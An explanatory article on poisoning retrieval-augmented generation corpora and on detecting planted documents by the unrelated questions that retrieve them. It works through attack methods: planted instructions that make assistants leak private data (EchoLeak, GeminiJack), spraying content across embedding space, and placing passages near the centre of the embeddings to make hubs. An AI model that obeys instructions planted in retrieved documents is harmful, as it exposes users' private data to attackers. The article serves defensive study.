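# Detecting poisoned documents by the unrelated questions that retrieve them

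## How does a document reach a language model, and what makes it poisoned?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first searching a collection of documents, called the corpus, and then giving the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. Company help desks, search engines and research assistants work this way. Anyone who can add a document to the corpus may be able to influence the answers, and a document added for that purpose is called poisoned. Some attackers write a single document to match questions on many subjects. The system can then keep retrieving that document for unrelated questions, a pattern defenders can look for.

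The term RAG dates from 2020, when *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) combined the knowledge a language model stores in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, with a searchable index of Wikipedia. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives three reasons for retrieving documents. Models generate made-up facts, were not trained on a company's private files, and have no information from after their training. Supplying documents when the user asks a question eases all of these problems and lets the system show where an answer came from.

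### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant, "Can I claim a taxi home after a late meeting?" Before she typed the question, software had already collected the company's files, cut them into passages called chunks, and stored each chunk separately in an index. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, and Jurafsky and Martin still give about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as an example of a chunk's size. Systems cut files partly because the models that process the text can take in only so much at once. Cutting text into passages of fixed length also seems to improve results. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in preliminary trials, such passages gave better retrieval and better answers than natural paragraphs.

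Chunking splits a sixty-page staff handbook into a couple of hundred items in the index, and the retriever ranks each one separately for each question.

When the question arrives, the retriever scores the chunks against it and returns the k highest-ranked, called the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k set to 5 or 10. The retrieval system then builds a prompt from the retrieved chunks, followed by an instruction such as "answer this question from these texts" and the question. The language model generates a continuation of this prompt. If retrieval worked, one of the chunks contains the company's rule on late taxis, and the model repeats it.

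Current systems add steps to the basic procedure. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites the question into one or more search queries, re-ranks the candidates, attaches the source and date to each passage and asks the model for citations. Jurafsky and Martin also describe agent-based RAG, in which the system decides whether to search and in which collection. These steps change which chunks enter the prompt, but a chunk still has to be in the final selection to affect the answer. The basic procedure also does not check whether a chunk is true. The retriever ranks chunks by estimated relevance, and a false statement about taxis is as relevant to the question as a correct one.

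### Matching by words and matching by meaning

Lexical retrieval scores documents by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. A shared word adds more to the score if few documents in the corpus contain it. Repeating the word also raises the score, though by less each time, and the formula corrects for length so that long documents don't score higher merely because they contain more words. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the weighting of rare words with Shakespeare's 37 plays, where "Romeo", which occurs in one play, has a weight of 1.57 and "good", which occurs in all of them, has a weight of 0. In the employee's question, "taxi" would add a lot to the score and "after" almost nothing. However, the words must match exactly, so if the expenses policy contains only the phrase "cab fares", the word "taxi" adds nothing to its score.

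Dense retrieval avoids this problem by comparing meanings. A neural network, the encoder, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per text. Their example is the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a sentence about "the villain Sauron". A word-matching system has trouble matching the two, while a dense one can place "bad guy" near "villain". The search is fast because the encoder processes the chunks in advance and only has to process the question when it is asked. On a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval, against 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on another set, 68.8% to 63.2%, probably in part because the people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and reused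 its words. Hybrid systems combine the two methods.

The usual measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the dot product (the sum of the products of each pair of numbers), and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows that the two lists describe. For example, with embeddings of only two numbers, the taxi question might be (4, 3), a chunk on travel claims (12, 5) and a chunk on parental leave (−5, 12). Their lengths are 5, 13 and 13. The dot product of the question with the travel chunk is 48 + 15 = 63, so the cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. With the parental-leave chunk, the dot product is −20 + 36 = 16, so the cosine is 16/65, or about 0.25. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The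 travel chunk has the higher cosine, so it ranks first.

The ranking uses only the order of the scores. If the corpus held nothing on travel, the parental-leave chunk might well come first with its score of 0.25, and the system would pass it to the model unless the operator had set a minimum score.

### What a poisoned document can do

A poisoned document is one that someone placed in the corpus to change what the system retrieves or answers. An outdated expenses policy that nobody remembered to delete can mislead the model just as badly, but it isn't poisoned, because nobody put it there to mislead.

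To change an answer, the retriever must return the poisoned document for the question, and the model must then produce the attacker's answer from it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. In one of their experiments, they added five malicious texts per target question to a corpus of 2,681,468 clean ones, with no access to the retriever or the model. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. The paper tested models of its time, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and the attacker knew the questions in advance, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. The experiment does show that poisoned texts can change answers even when they are rare in the corpus.

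The simplest payload is a false claim. Zou and colleagues mention a wrong name for a company's chief executive, a false report that a firm faces bankruptcy, and a product recommendation that favours one brand. A document can also carry instructions for the model, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) recounts a demonstration by the firm Noma Security in which one shared Google Doc with embedded instructions caused Google's Gemini search to leak months of private emails and documents. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes another variant under *False RAG Entry Injection*, in which a passage inside an ordinary search result imitates a separate result, possibly with its own forged title, author and date. A document can also carry spam or, more dangerously,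 a phishing link, which *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists among the things an attacker might attach.

A poisoned document can do harm even if the model ignores it, because the top-k has a fixed number of places and a document that takes one pushes out another. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured this effect without a language model. For each of 300 test questions on a scientific corpus of 5,183 documents, they added five documents aimed at that question, about 0.1% of the corpus. With a hybrid retriever, the share of questions whose top ten held at least one relevant document fell from 66.3% to 54.7%. A standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top, fell from 0.465 to 0.183.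 More than half of the questions still kept some good evidence, but it was lower down the list and next to the planted text. The setting favours the attacker, who knew the full question when writing each document.

### Who can add one

According to *DenialRAG* (2026), the attacker only needs a way to add text to the corpus, not access to the model's weights, its system prompt, the retriever's parameters or the servers. Organisations give people the ability to add text freely, often without thinking of it as access to an AI system.

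Staff can add documents wherever the index covers a wiki or a shared drive, and customers can if a support assistant indexes the files they upload. An assistant that searches a mailbox takes in whatever strangers send to that address. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Retrieval Content Crafting* lists email as a possible carrier and ordinary ingestion as a way in. Where the corpus includes public web pages, anyone who can publish or edit a page may contribute. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Li and colleagues point to a less obvious route, the ready-made datasets on open platforms such as Hugging Face, which come with their embeddings already computed. Someone who tampers with one of these datasets can change the embeddings as well as the text, so an embedding may not match its text.

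Researchers have studied attacks through this entry point far more than defences against them. In 42 of the 64 attack papers covered by *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attack works mainly by inserting content before retrieval. Only four defence papers deal mainly with control at that point, meaning the integrity and origin of what is in the corpus.

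Poisoning a corpus differs from poisoning training data. The American standards institute NIST (2025) lists control over the data a model learns from as a separate capability from control over the documents and web pages it reads at run time. Poisoning training data changes the model's parameters. *ToxicRAG* (2026) notes that poisoning a corpus instead changes an external collection and can affect answers without any retraining. A poisoned document therefore starts to work as soon as the system has indexed it, and it remains available for later questions. Corpus poisoning is also far easier to undo. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index updates a RAG system's stored knowledge, and deleting a bad document works on the same principle, provided that no copy survives elsewhere in the corpus. If a web page is in both the corpus and the training data, cleaning the index leaves the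 trained model unchanged.

A defender can also log which chunks a RAG system's retriever returned for each question, and at what rank. Training produces no comparable list of the texts that influenced a given answer.

### Two files in a retrieval log

Here is a small invented log of that kind. The company's assistant returns three chunks per question, and the table shows the rank of two files whenever they appeared in those three.

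| Question | Expenses policy | Office notes |
|---|---|---|
| Can I claim a taxi home after a late meeting? | 1 | – |
| What is the hotel limit for Paris? | 1 | – |
| Do I need a receipt for parking? | 1 | – |
| How do I claim mileage? | 2 | – |
| Who approves a client dinner? | 1 | – |
| When does the company repay expenses? | 1 | – |
| Can I claim a season ticket? | 2 | – |
| What is the daily meal allowance? | 1 | – |
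| Does the company pay my phone bill abroad? | 3 | – |
| What if I lose a receipt? | 1 | – |
| How long is parental leave? | – | 2 |
| Why does the third-floor printer keep jamming? | – | 1 |
| What happens to my contract after the merger? | – | 3 |

The retriever returned the expenses policy for ten questions, all of them about expenses, as it should. It returned the office notes for only three, but those were about parental leave, a printer fault and a merger. These topics share hardly any vocabulary, so one would expect the questions' embeddings to lie well apart, and it is unusual for one document to rank in the top three for all of them. The same pattern would appear if somebody had filled the document with material to catch as many questions as possible, so the office notes are worth a few minutes' review. A simple count would flag the expenses policy instead.

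But this pattern could easily have an innocent explanation. The file may contain the minutes of a staff meeting that covered all three topics. The log lists files, but the retriever returns chunks, so each question may have matched a different chunk that answered it, as would happen with any staff handbook. The corpus may also have no proper document on the merger, so the notes ranked third for lack of a better match. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that some items turn up for many unrelated questions because of the geometry of embeddings alone, without anyone planning it. Three questions are also a very small sample. A reviewer would have to open the file, read the chunks the retriever returned, and find out who added them and when.

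The ordinary-looking record doesn't prove that the expenses policy is safe either. If someone had changed one line of the policy, such as the address where employees send their bank details, the log would show the same ten rows.

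## Why would an attacker write one document to match many questions?

A poisoned document has no effect until the retriever returns it, and the attacker seldom knows what people will ask. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Sung and colleagues, the attacker had the questions in advance, but someone who emails a company from outside has to guess them. If the guesses are poor, a document that matches many questions is still more likely to be retrieved than one that matches only a few.

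In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 11 standard test collections, including news, finance and scientific abstracts, without tailoring the instructions to match any question. They then ran ordinary questions against the collections. The retriever never returned the planted text, whatever the size of the collection or the length of the question. This is unsurprising because an instruction to forward somebody's files has little in common with a question about travel reimbursement, so legitimate documents on travel outrank it.

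The attacker has to add material that the retriever will return. Chang and colleagues developed a way to do this for one question at a time, with nearly 100% success, for as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's embedding models. At that price, targeting 1,000 questions separately would cost only about $210, but the attacker would need to know the 1,000 questions and get 1,000 items into the corpus.

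### One question, one subject or everything

An attacker can aim a document at a single question, at a subject such as expenses, or at whatever people ask. The table compares these choices.

| | One known question | One subject | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The question, at least roughly | What the users' work is about | No particular question, but often a sample of questions and the embedding model |
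| Documents needed | One to five per question in published tests | One or a few | One in an image-search test, up to 100 in a text-search test |
| Users reached | Those who ask that question | Those who ask about the subject | Potentially most users |
| Visibility in the retrieval log | Almost none | Ordinary overall, high within the subject | High count, spread over unrelated subjects |

An outsider can guess a subject that employees ask about more easily than the exact question one of them will ask. Nearly every company has staff who ask about expenses, for example, and an attacker can write a document on that subject without a list of their questions. Insiders are best placed to target a single question, since they may know what a colleague is about to look up.

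Writing one document to match many questions often takes more technical knowledge than targeting specific ones. Habler and colleagues assume an attacker who can sample the kind of questions users ask and knows which embedding model the system uses. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that used captions as the questions and images as the items to find. The attackers used 100 random questions to make one planted item, which then ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test questions. The planted item was a hub, meaning one that appears in the top-k for far more questions than the average item.

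Text search has proved harder to dominate. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) includes a test in which the attacker knows almost nothing about the questions and may plant up to 100 passages. Plain stuffing, or adding content so that a passage matches questions it does not answer, got no passage into the top 100 results. An earlier and more elaborate method put a planted passage in the top ten for fewer than 6% of questions. The paper's own method did better, so these results show only that crude broad attacks on text can fail.

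An attacker can also take a middle course and plant several documents that each match a group of questions. In *UniC-RAG* (2025), the attacker chooses a large and varied set of questions, sorts them into groups and makes one text for each group, so as to cover many questions with few documents. According to the paper, earlier methods needed a large number of planted texts to do this or performed poorly. An attacker who plants more documents can have each one match fewer questions, which makes it less conspicuous.

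### Reach and visibility at 10,000 questions a day

Suppose 2,000 employees each ask their company's assistant five questions a day, for a total of 10,000. For each question, the retriever returns the top five chunks from an index of 100,000. That is 50,000 retrievals a day, so the average chunk is retrieved once every two days. The table compares three poisoned documents, each a single chunk, that the retriever returns for 0.01%, 1% and 20% of the questions. In this simplified example, every employee is equally likely to encounter them.

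| Share of questions | Retrievals per day | Compared with the average chunk | Employees reached per day | Appearances if a reviewer reads 50 random questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 times | 1 | One in 200 days |
| 1% | 100 | 200 times | About 98 | One every two days |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4,000 times | About 1,340 | Ten a day |

The document at 0.01% is very hard to notice. Thousands of legitimate chunks will also have a day with one or two retrievals, and a reviewer who reads the log by hand would wait more than six months, on average, to see the document once. Anyone who looks will probably notice the document at 20%, because two thirds of the staff retrieve it on the first day, many of them while asking about something unrelated.

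At 1%, the count alone is weak evidence of poisoning. If 500 of the day's questions are about expenses and the retriever returns one document for a fifth of them, that document gets 100 retrievals from a single subject. The company's real expenses policy may well do the same. It would be much more unusual for a document to get 100 retrievals from questions about printers, parental leave, taxis and the merger. Habler and colleagues measured how evenly a document's retrievals are spread over all groups of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly even. Hubs planted to attract all questions scored 0.92, and hubs planted for one subject scored 0.06.

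They also say that a planted hub typically appears in the results for 20–50% or more of questions, while a normal document is expected to appear for 2–5%. The lower range doesn't apply to every system, because the average share is the number of results per question divided by the number of items in the index. That is about 0.4% in their tests, with 20 results from some 5,000 items, and 0.005% in the example above. In a large index, a document that appears for 2% of questions would be very unusual.

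A visible document can still be the better choice for the attacker if nobody checks quickly. If the company removed the document at 20% after one day, that document would already have reached the model 2,000 times. The document at 0.01% would take about five and a half years to reach the model as many times.

### What the document has to carry

Whether an attacker gains anything from those 2,000 retrievals depends on the payload. A false claim about a company's next chief executive is useful only when somebody asks about the chief executive. Retrieving it for a question about a jammed printer doesn't help the attacker, and it leaves a trace. An instruction to the model, an advertisement or a phishing link can work in an answer on any subject, so matching many questions makes most sense for payloads like these. *UniC-RAG* assumes such a payload, with a single goal that holds for all the targeted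 questions.

An attacker's payload has to be text that the model can read and act on. Because the system indexes chunks separately, the payload also has to be in the same chunk as the text that gets the chunk retrieved. If people can open the document, the attacker has another reason to keep it readable, since a page of nonsense looks suspicious.

Some attackers only want to make the search worse. They don't need a message, only places in the top-k, and nonsense will do if the retriever ranks it highly enough. But one document can do only limited damage. In the example, the document retrieved for 20% of questions takes 2,000 of the day's 50,000 places, or 4%, and leaves four legitimate chunks in each prompt it enters. To fill all five places for a fifth of the questions, the attacker would need five documents that each appear that often. An attacker with a working instruction might need only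 one place. Degrading search on a large scale is therefore likely to leave more traces in the log than stealing data. A reviewer may also find these files easier to judge, although a badly scanned PDF can look much the same.

### Term dumping on the early web

Long before anyone connected a language model to a search engine, web spammers had to choose between matching many queries and ranking high for a few. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) catalogued the techniques spammers were using, after working with experts at a major search company and examining numerous spam pages.

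Search engines of the time scored a page p for a query q with variants of this formula, in which the sum runs over every term t that the page and the query share:

TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)

TF(t) is the share of the page's words that are t, and IDF(t) is higher when fewer pages contain t. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so TF is 0.2. The word occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, which gives an IDF of 10, and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the query "apple".

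A spammer could repeat a few chosen words to raise a page's score for a few queries, or include many different words to get some score for many queries. Spammers sometimes took the second approach, called dumping, as far as putting entire dictionaries into a page. Under the formula, dumping gives each word a lower score than repeating it would. If the page of 30 words consisted of 30 different words, "apple" would have a TF of 1/30 and the page would score about 0.33 instead of 2. The page would match queries for any of its 30 words, but for "apple" it would rank below any page that was really about apples.

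Dumping worked on rare words because when only a couple of pages in the collection are relevant to a query, even a page with a low score appears among the top results. The office notes in the previous section may have ranked third for the merger question for the same reason.

Another of the techniques, phrase stitching, more closely resembles today's broad documents. Spammers joined sentences from different sources, and the page could then appear for queries on any of their topics. The page made no sense as a whole, but each fragment read normally. Spammers also hid their work from visitors and from the search companies' editors. Some printed the added words in the background colour, while others had the server send one page to the search engine and a different one to people.

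Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10–15% of the web's content was spam, but that figure covers every technique, including networks of links, and they had no data on how common each one was. Their paper is good evidence that real attackers tried to match many queries when it benefited them, but it doesn't show how many did.

### EchoLeak, GeminiJack and Zenity's single document

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was designed in part to match many questions. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and chats, so an outsider could reach it by sending an email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Once Copilot retrieved the email to answer a later question, instructions in it could make the model send private data to the attacker.

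An attacker could study the target and guess the likely questions, but this "yields a relatively poor retrieval rate", according to Ravia (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An email that occupies one point in the embedding space is close to only a few questions. Aim Labs, the research group that found the EchoLeak flaw, therefore used what it calls RAG spraying, which spreads malicious content over as much of the embedding space as possible. An attacker can do this with many emails or with one very long email that the system cuts into chunks. The researchers chose the long email and wrote its parts to match different workplace subjects.

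Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. He gives no figures, and in explaining the method he assumes that Copilot searches by embeddings, which Aim Labs could not confirm. The demonstration supports the claim that spraying can work on a commercial product, but it doesn't show how wide a range of questions retrieved the email.

An attacker who emails one employee has only that person's questions to work with, which helps to explain why Aim Labs wanted breadth. If the employee asks ten questions a day, a document that matches 0.01% of them would be retrieved about once in 1,000 days, one that matches 1% about once every ten days, and one that matches 20% about twice a day. The defender has the same few questions to work with, so even the 20% document would appear in the mailbox's log only about ten times in a five-day week.

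Each chunk of the long email may look like a narrow text on one subject, so a defender reading the retrieval log would see the full range of questions that retrieve the email only by combining the retrievals of all its chunks. If the attacker sent many short emails instead, the defender would have to combine retrievals by sender. Aim Labs also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited, which hides the email from the user, but a log kept by the retriever would still contain it.

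EchoLeak was a demonstration by Aim Security, which found the flaw in January 2025 and published it after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). SC Media reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

GeminiJack, Noma Security's attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, targeted a narrower range of questions. In Noma's example, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an attacker shares a document about budgets that contains hidden instructions. When any employee later asks Gemini about the company's budgets, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions. The attacker doesn't need to predict the exact question and can reach many people, but the document targets questions about only one subject.

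The instructions could have told Gemini to collect documents on other subjects, such as salaries or legal affairs, so a document that matches only a narrow set of questions can still be used to steal information on many subjects. Google confirmed Noma's findings and said it had fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek describes what an attacker could have done and reports no victims, so this too counts as a demonstration.

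Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*, published in August 2024, demonstrates an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that targets a single question. In its invented scenario, an employee wants to mislead a colleague about who Microsoft's next chief executive will be. She writes a document for that question and shares it with him, and Copilot repeats the false name. Copilot also shows him where the answer came from, so a careful reader could see that she wrote the document. A follow-up, Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, also aims one file at one question, this time about Japanese swords.

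Zenity treats retrieval as easy once the attacker knows the question. Chang and colleagues found that the simple approach brings only modest gains in realistic collections, so Zenity's success in one test may be weak evidence of how the approach would work in a corpus with many competing documents.

In a Cisco blog post about planted hubs, Chang, Habler and Narajala list GeminiJack and the Zenity case as "real-world incidents". Both involved real products, but neither was an attack in the wild, and neither needed a document that matched unrelated questions. A monitor looking for such documents might have caught EchoLeak's email, but it would probably not have flagged a budget file retrieved by questions about budgets.

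## How can one document rank highly for questions on unrelated subjects?

A document can contain a separate passage for each subject, as Aim Labs' long email did, or a single passage that the retriever scores highly for all of them. How well either approach works depends on whether the system matches words or embeddings, and on how it splits documents into chunks.

### A very long page under BM25

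BM25 adds up a score over every word t that the question and the document share:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

f is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length in the corpus, and IDF(t) is again the weight for rare words. k₁ limits how much repetition helps, and b sets how much length matters. Common values are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. The part after IDF(t) is the term-frequency factor. IDF(t) is the same for every document, so this factor determines which of two documents scores higher for a given word.

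Suppose an expenses page of average length uses "taxi" twice. Its factor is 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2), or about 1.4. A spammer's page that is 50 times as long and uses "taxi" once has a factor of 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 37.75), or about 0.05. The ordinary page scores about 29 times as much for that word. To match that score, the long page would have to use "taxi" about 76 times. If the average page has 100 words, the long one has 5,000, so it could repeat only about 65 different words that often. Like the dictionary pages of the early web, it can rank highly only for searches that few other pages match well.

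In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used software to search for 50-token passages with the highest average BM25 score over a group of questions. The search produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. They added 50 of these passages to a corpus of about 2.7 million and got a success rate of 0%, probably because "what" occurs in so many documents that its IDF is tiny, and the term-frequency factor can't exceed 2.2 however often a word is repeated. The test covered one automated method, so it doesn't show that BM25 is safe from a passage written for one question, which can repeat that question's rare words.

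### How chunking removes the length penalty

Suppose somebody uploads a 2,000-word file with twenty 100-word sections, each on a different workplace subject. If the system indexed the file as one item in a corpus where items average 100 words, a word used twice in the file would have a factor of about 0.22. But a RAG system usually splits a file into chunks before indexing it. If each section becomes a chunk, the system holds twenty items of average length, and a word used twice in one of them has a factor of 1.4. The file's total length then doesn't lower the ranking of its chunks against legitimate chunks on the same subjects.

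Systems often cut documents into chunks of equal length, so BM25's length correction has almost no effect, even if the attacker does nothing. *UniC-RAG*, for example, split a copy of Wikipedia into 47,778,385 chunks of 100 tokens.

Chunking has a similar effect on dense search. A single embedding of a file on twenty subjects may not be very close to any of them, but splitting the file into twenty chunks gives each subject its own embedding, near the questions on that subject. The attacker faces some uncertainty, because a cut in the wrong place can mix two subjects or separate the payload from the text that gets the chunk retrieved.

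A file like this needs no mathematics or unusual text to rank highly for unrelated questions. It is much stranger for a single chunk to do so, and explaining that takes some geometry.

### The point between the questions

Three unrelated questions could have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that the cosine between any two is 0. A document whose embedding is their average, in the direction (1, 1, 1), has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each question. If the best unpoisoned document for one of the questions has a cosine of only 0.5 with it, the averaged document ranks higher, even though it isn't about that question's subject. An unpoisoned document with a cosine of 0.8 would still rank above the averaged one.

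As the number of unrelated questions grows, the average of their embeddings becomes less similar to each one. If the embeddings of n questions are orthogonal, the cosine similarity between their average and each question is 1/√n, which is only 0.1 for 100 questions. A text at the average of thousands of such questions would be close to none of them.

Real question embeddings, however, do point partly in the same direction. If two questions picked at random have an average cosine of s, the centre of all the questions has an average cosine of about √s with them. Suppose every question embedding q is scaled to length 1 and their average is c. The average of q · c is then c · c, or |c|², and dividing by the length of c gives an average cosine of |c| between the questions and the centre. The average cosine between pairs of questions, s, is about |c|², so |c| is about √s. Because s is below 1,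 √s is larger than s. For example, an average cosine of 0.2 between questions means an average of about 0.45 between the questions and the centre.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured these quantities for image search, where people type a caption to find an image. In ImageBind, a model that embeds both text and images, a random caption had an average cosine of 0.219 with the other captions. The rule predicts an average cosine of about 0.47 between the centre and the captions, and they measured 0.454. An image and its own caption had an average cosine of only 0.311, so the centre was closer to a typical caption than the caption's own image was. They couldn't place an image exactly at the centre, but they moved one close enough to average 0.392 with the captions, still above 0.311.

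### Why high dimensions favour the centre

The advantage of the centre depends on the number of dimensions. In an idealised corpus, documents vary independently in each of d dimensions with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a document to the centre is then about d, while the squared distance between two documents is about 2d, because both deviate from the centre. A typical document is therefore nearer to the centre than to another typical document, whatever d is. But a large corpus also contains some pairs that are unusually close, and the number of dimensions determines how much closer than typical they can be.

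With 10 dimensions, the squared distance between two documents averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 9. The squared distance from a document to the centre is about 10, and in a large corpus many documents have a neighbour nearer than that. With 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two documents averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of only about 89. The centre is at about 1,000, so a neighbour's squared distance would have to be about 11 standard deviations below average to be nearer, which practically never happens. A document at the centre would therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other document.

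The same arithmetic explains why unpoisoned documents leave the centre empty. In 1,000 dimensions, their distance from the centre is about 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so they form a thin shell around it. A text at the centre would have to be average in all 1,000 dimensions, which is unlikely because real text usually has a particular subject. According to Zhang and colleagues, natural hubs emerge in the central, dense regions of the space, but they still lie outside the empty centre.

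Li and colleagues found this gap in real embeddings too, and they call an attack that exploits it the Black-Hole Attack. When they embedded HotpotQA, a standard collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, almost no passages were near the centre. They then grouped similar passages into clusters, and the middle of each cluster was also nearly empty.

They also proved a condition under which the centre is nearer to a given document than any other document is. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the condition uses an effective number of dimensions:

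d_eff = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The effective dimension, d_eff, is 1,000 if 1,000 independent directions have equal variance, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. Roughly, d_eff has to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of documents, and no single direction may dominate. For the idealised corpus, the exact condition holds with 99% probability from about 370 dimensions for 1,000 documents, and from about 510 for a million. A corpus a thousand times larger therefore needs only about 40% more dimensions. Embeddings of 768 or 1,024 numbers are common, although their effective dimension is lower.

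The theorem assumes that the documents form a single bell-shaped cloud, but a real corpus forms many clusters, and its overall centre may not be close to any of them. In tests on real embeddings, the overall centre was the nearest neighbour of many items in a small collection, but of fewer and fewer as the collection grew to 100,000. The centres of clusters of about 100 documents did much better. At every collection size, they were the nearest neighbours of more than 84% of vectors by ordinary distance and more than 74% by cosine. The geometry is therefore strong evidence that one text can dominate a small neighbourhood, but weaker evidence that one can dominate a whole corpus.

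### One image for 25,000 captions

An attacker who knows where the centre is still needs an item whose embedding lies there. This is relatively easy with images, because an attacker can move the embedding gradually by making small changes to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues altered ordinary pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255 so that people would still see the original. They aimed at the centre of 100 captions and added one altered picture to a collection of 5,000.

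With ImageBind, the planted picture ranked first for an average of 85% of the 25,000 captions, the result Habler and colleagues cite. Across the four embedding models tested, the average ranged from 62% to 98%. Using more than 100 captions helped little, presumably because 100 are already enough to locate the centre well.

In another test, they aimed the planted picture at the medoid, the real caption nearest to the middle of the group, instead of at the calculated centre. The picture then ranked first for only 11.8% of captions. Even the most central real caption was evidently too far from the empty middle to be a good target.

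Search by image, where both the query and the results are pictures, proved harder to attack. The planted picture ranked first for only 4–20% of queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pictures lie closer to other pictures than to captions, so a planted picture has to outrank much closer genuine matches. The planted picture appeared in the top ten for 67–91% of queries, but the collection held only 200 pictures, so the top ten made up 5% of it.

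### One passage for thousands of text questions

Text search also compares text with text, which makes the attack harder, and an attacker can only change text in whole words. The attacker may therefore pick a point in the embedding space that no readable sentence, or no sentence at all, maps to.

Zhong and colleagues nevertheless made 50-token passages that came close enough to rank highly on some retrievers. They had full access to the retriever, so they could calculate how replacing a word would change the score, and they chose words that raised the average score over a training set of questions. They then counted how many new questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, had a planted passage in the top 20 results. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). The table shows the percentage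 of questions affected.

| Retriever | One passage, Zhong and colleagues | One passage, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas | 50 passages, Zhong and colleagues | 50 passages, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several sets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
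| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Contriever learned from raw text alone, while the other four retrievers also learned from questions paired with relevant passages. In the original results, a single passage affected 84.2% of questions on Contriever and at most 1% on the other four, which suggested that training on real questions protects a retriever from a single broad passage. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reproduced this result for ANCE and for DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, but not for the fine-tuned version of Contriever. They suspect that the original 0.5% for that version was a typing error. Their own figure is probably more reliable because it is the average of five runs.

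Zhong and colleagues affected many more questions by using more passages. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, they affected at least half of the questions on every retriever in the table. But the software made each passage for a different group of similar questions, so this result doesn't show that any single passage matched every question.

Part of Contriever's weakness may come from how these experiments scored passages. Both papers used the dot product, which equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings, so a longer embedding can raise a passage's score. In one of the tests by Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, the Contriever embeddings of planted passages had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for normal ones. Leaving out the question's length, which is the same for both, a normal passage with a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.69 × 0.8, or about 1.35. A planted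 passage with a cosine of 0.2 scores 8.51 × 0.2, or about 1.70, and ranks higher. On Dragon+, a newer retriever that was less vulnerable, the average lengths were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for normal ones, so planted passages gained little. Ranking by cosine would remove this advantage, but neither paper reports how many questions a single passage would affect in that case.

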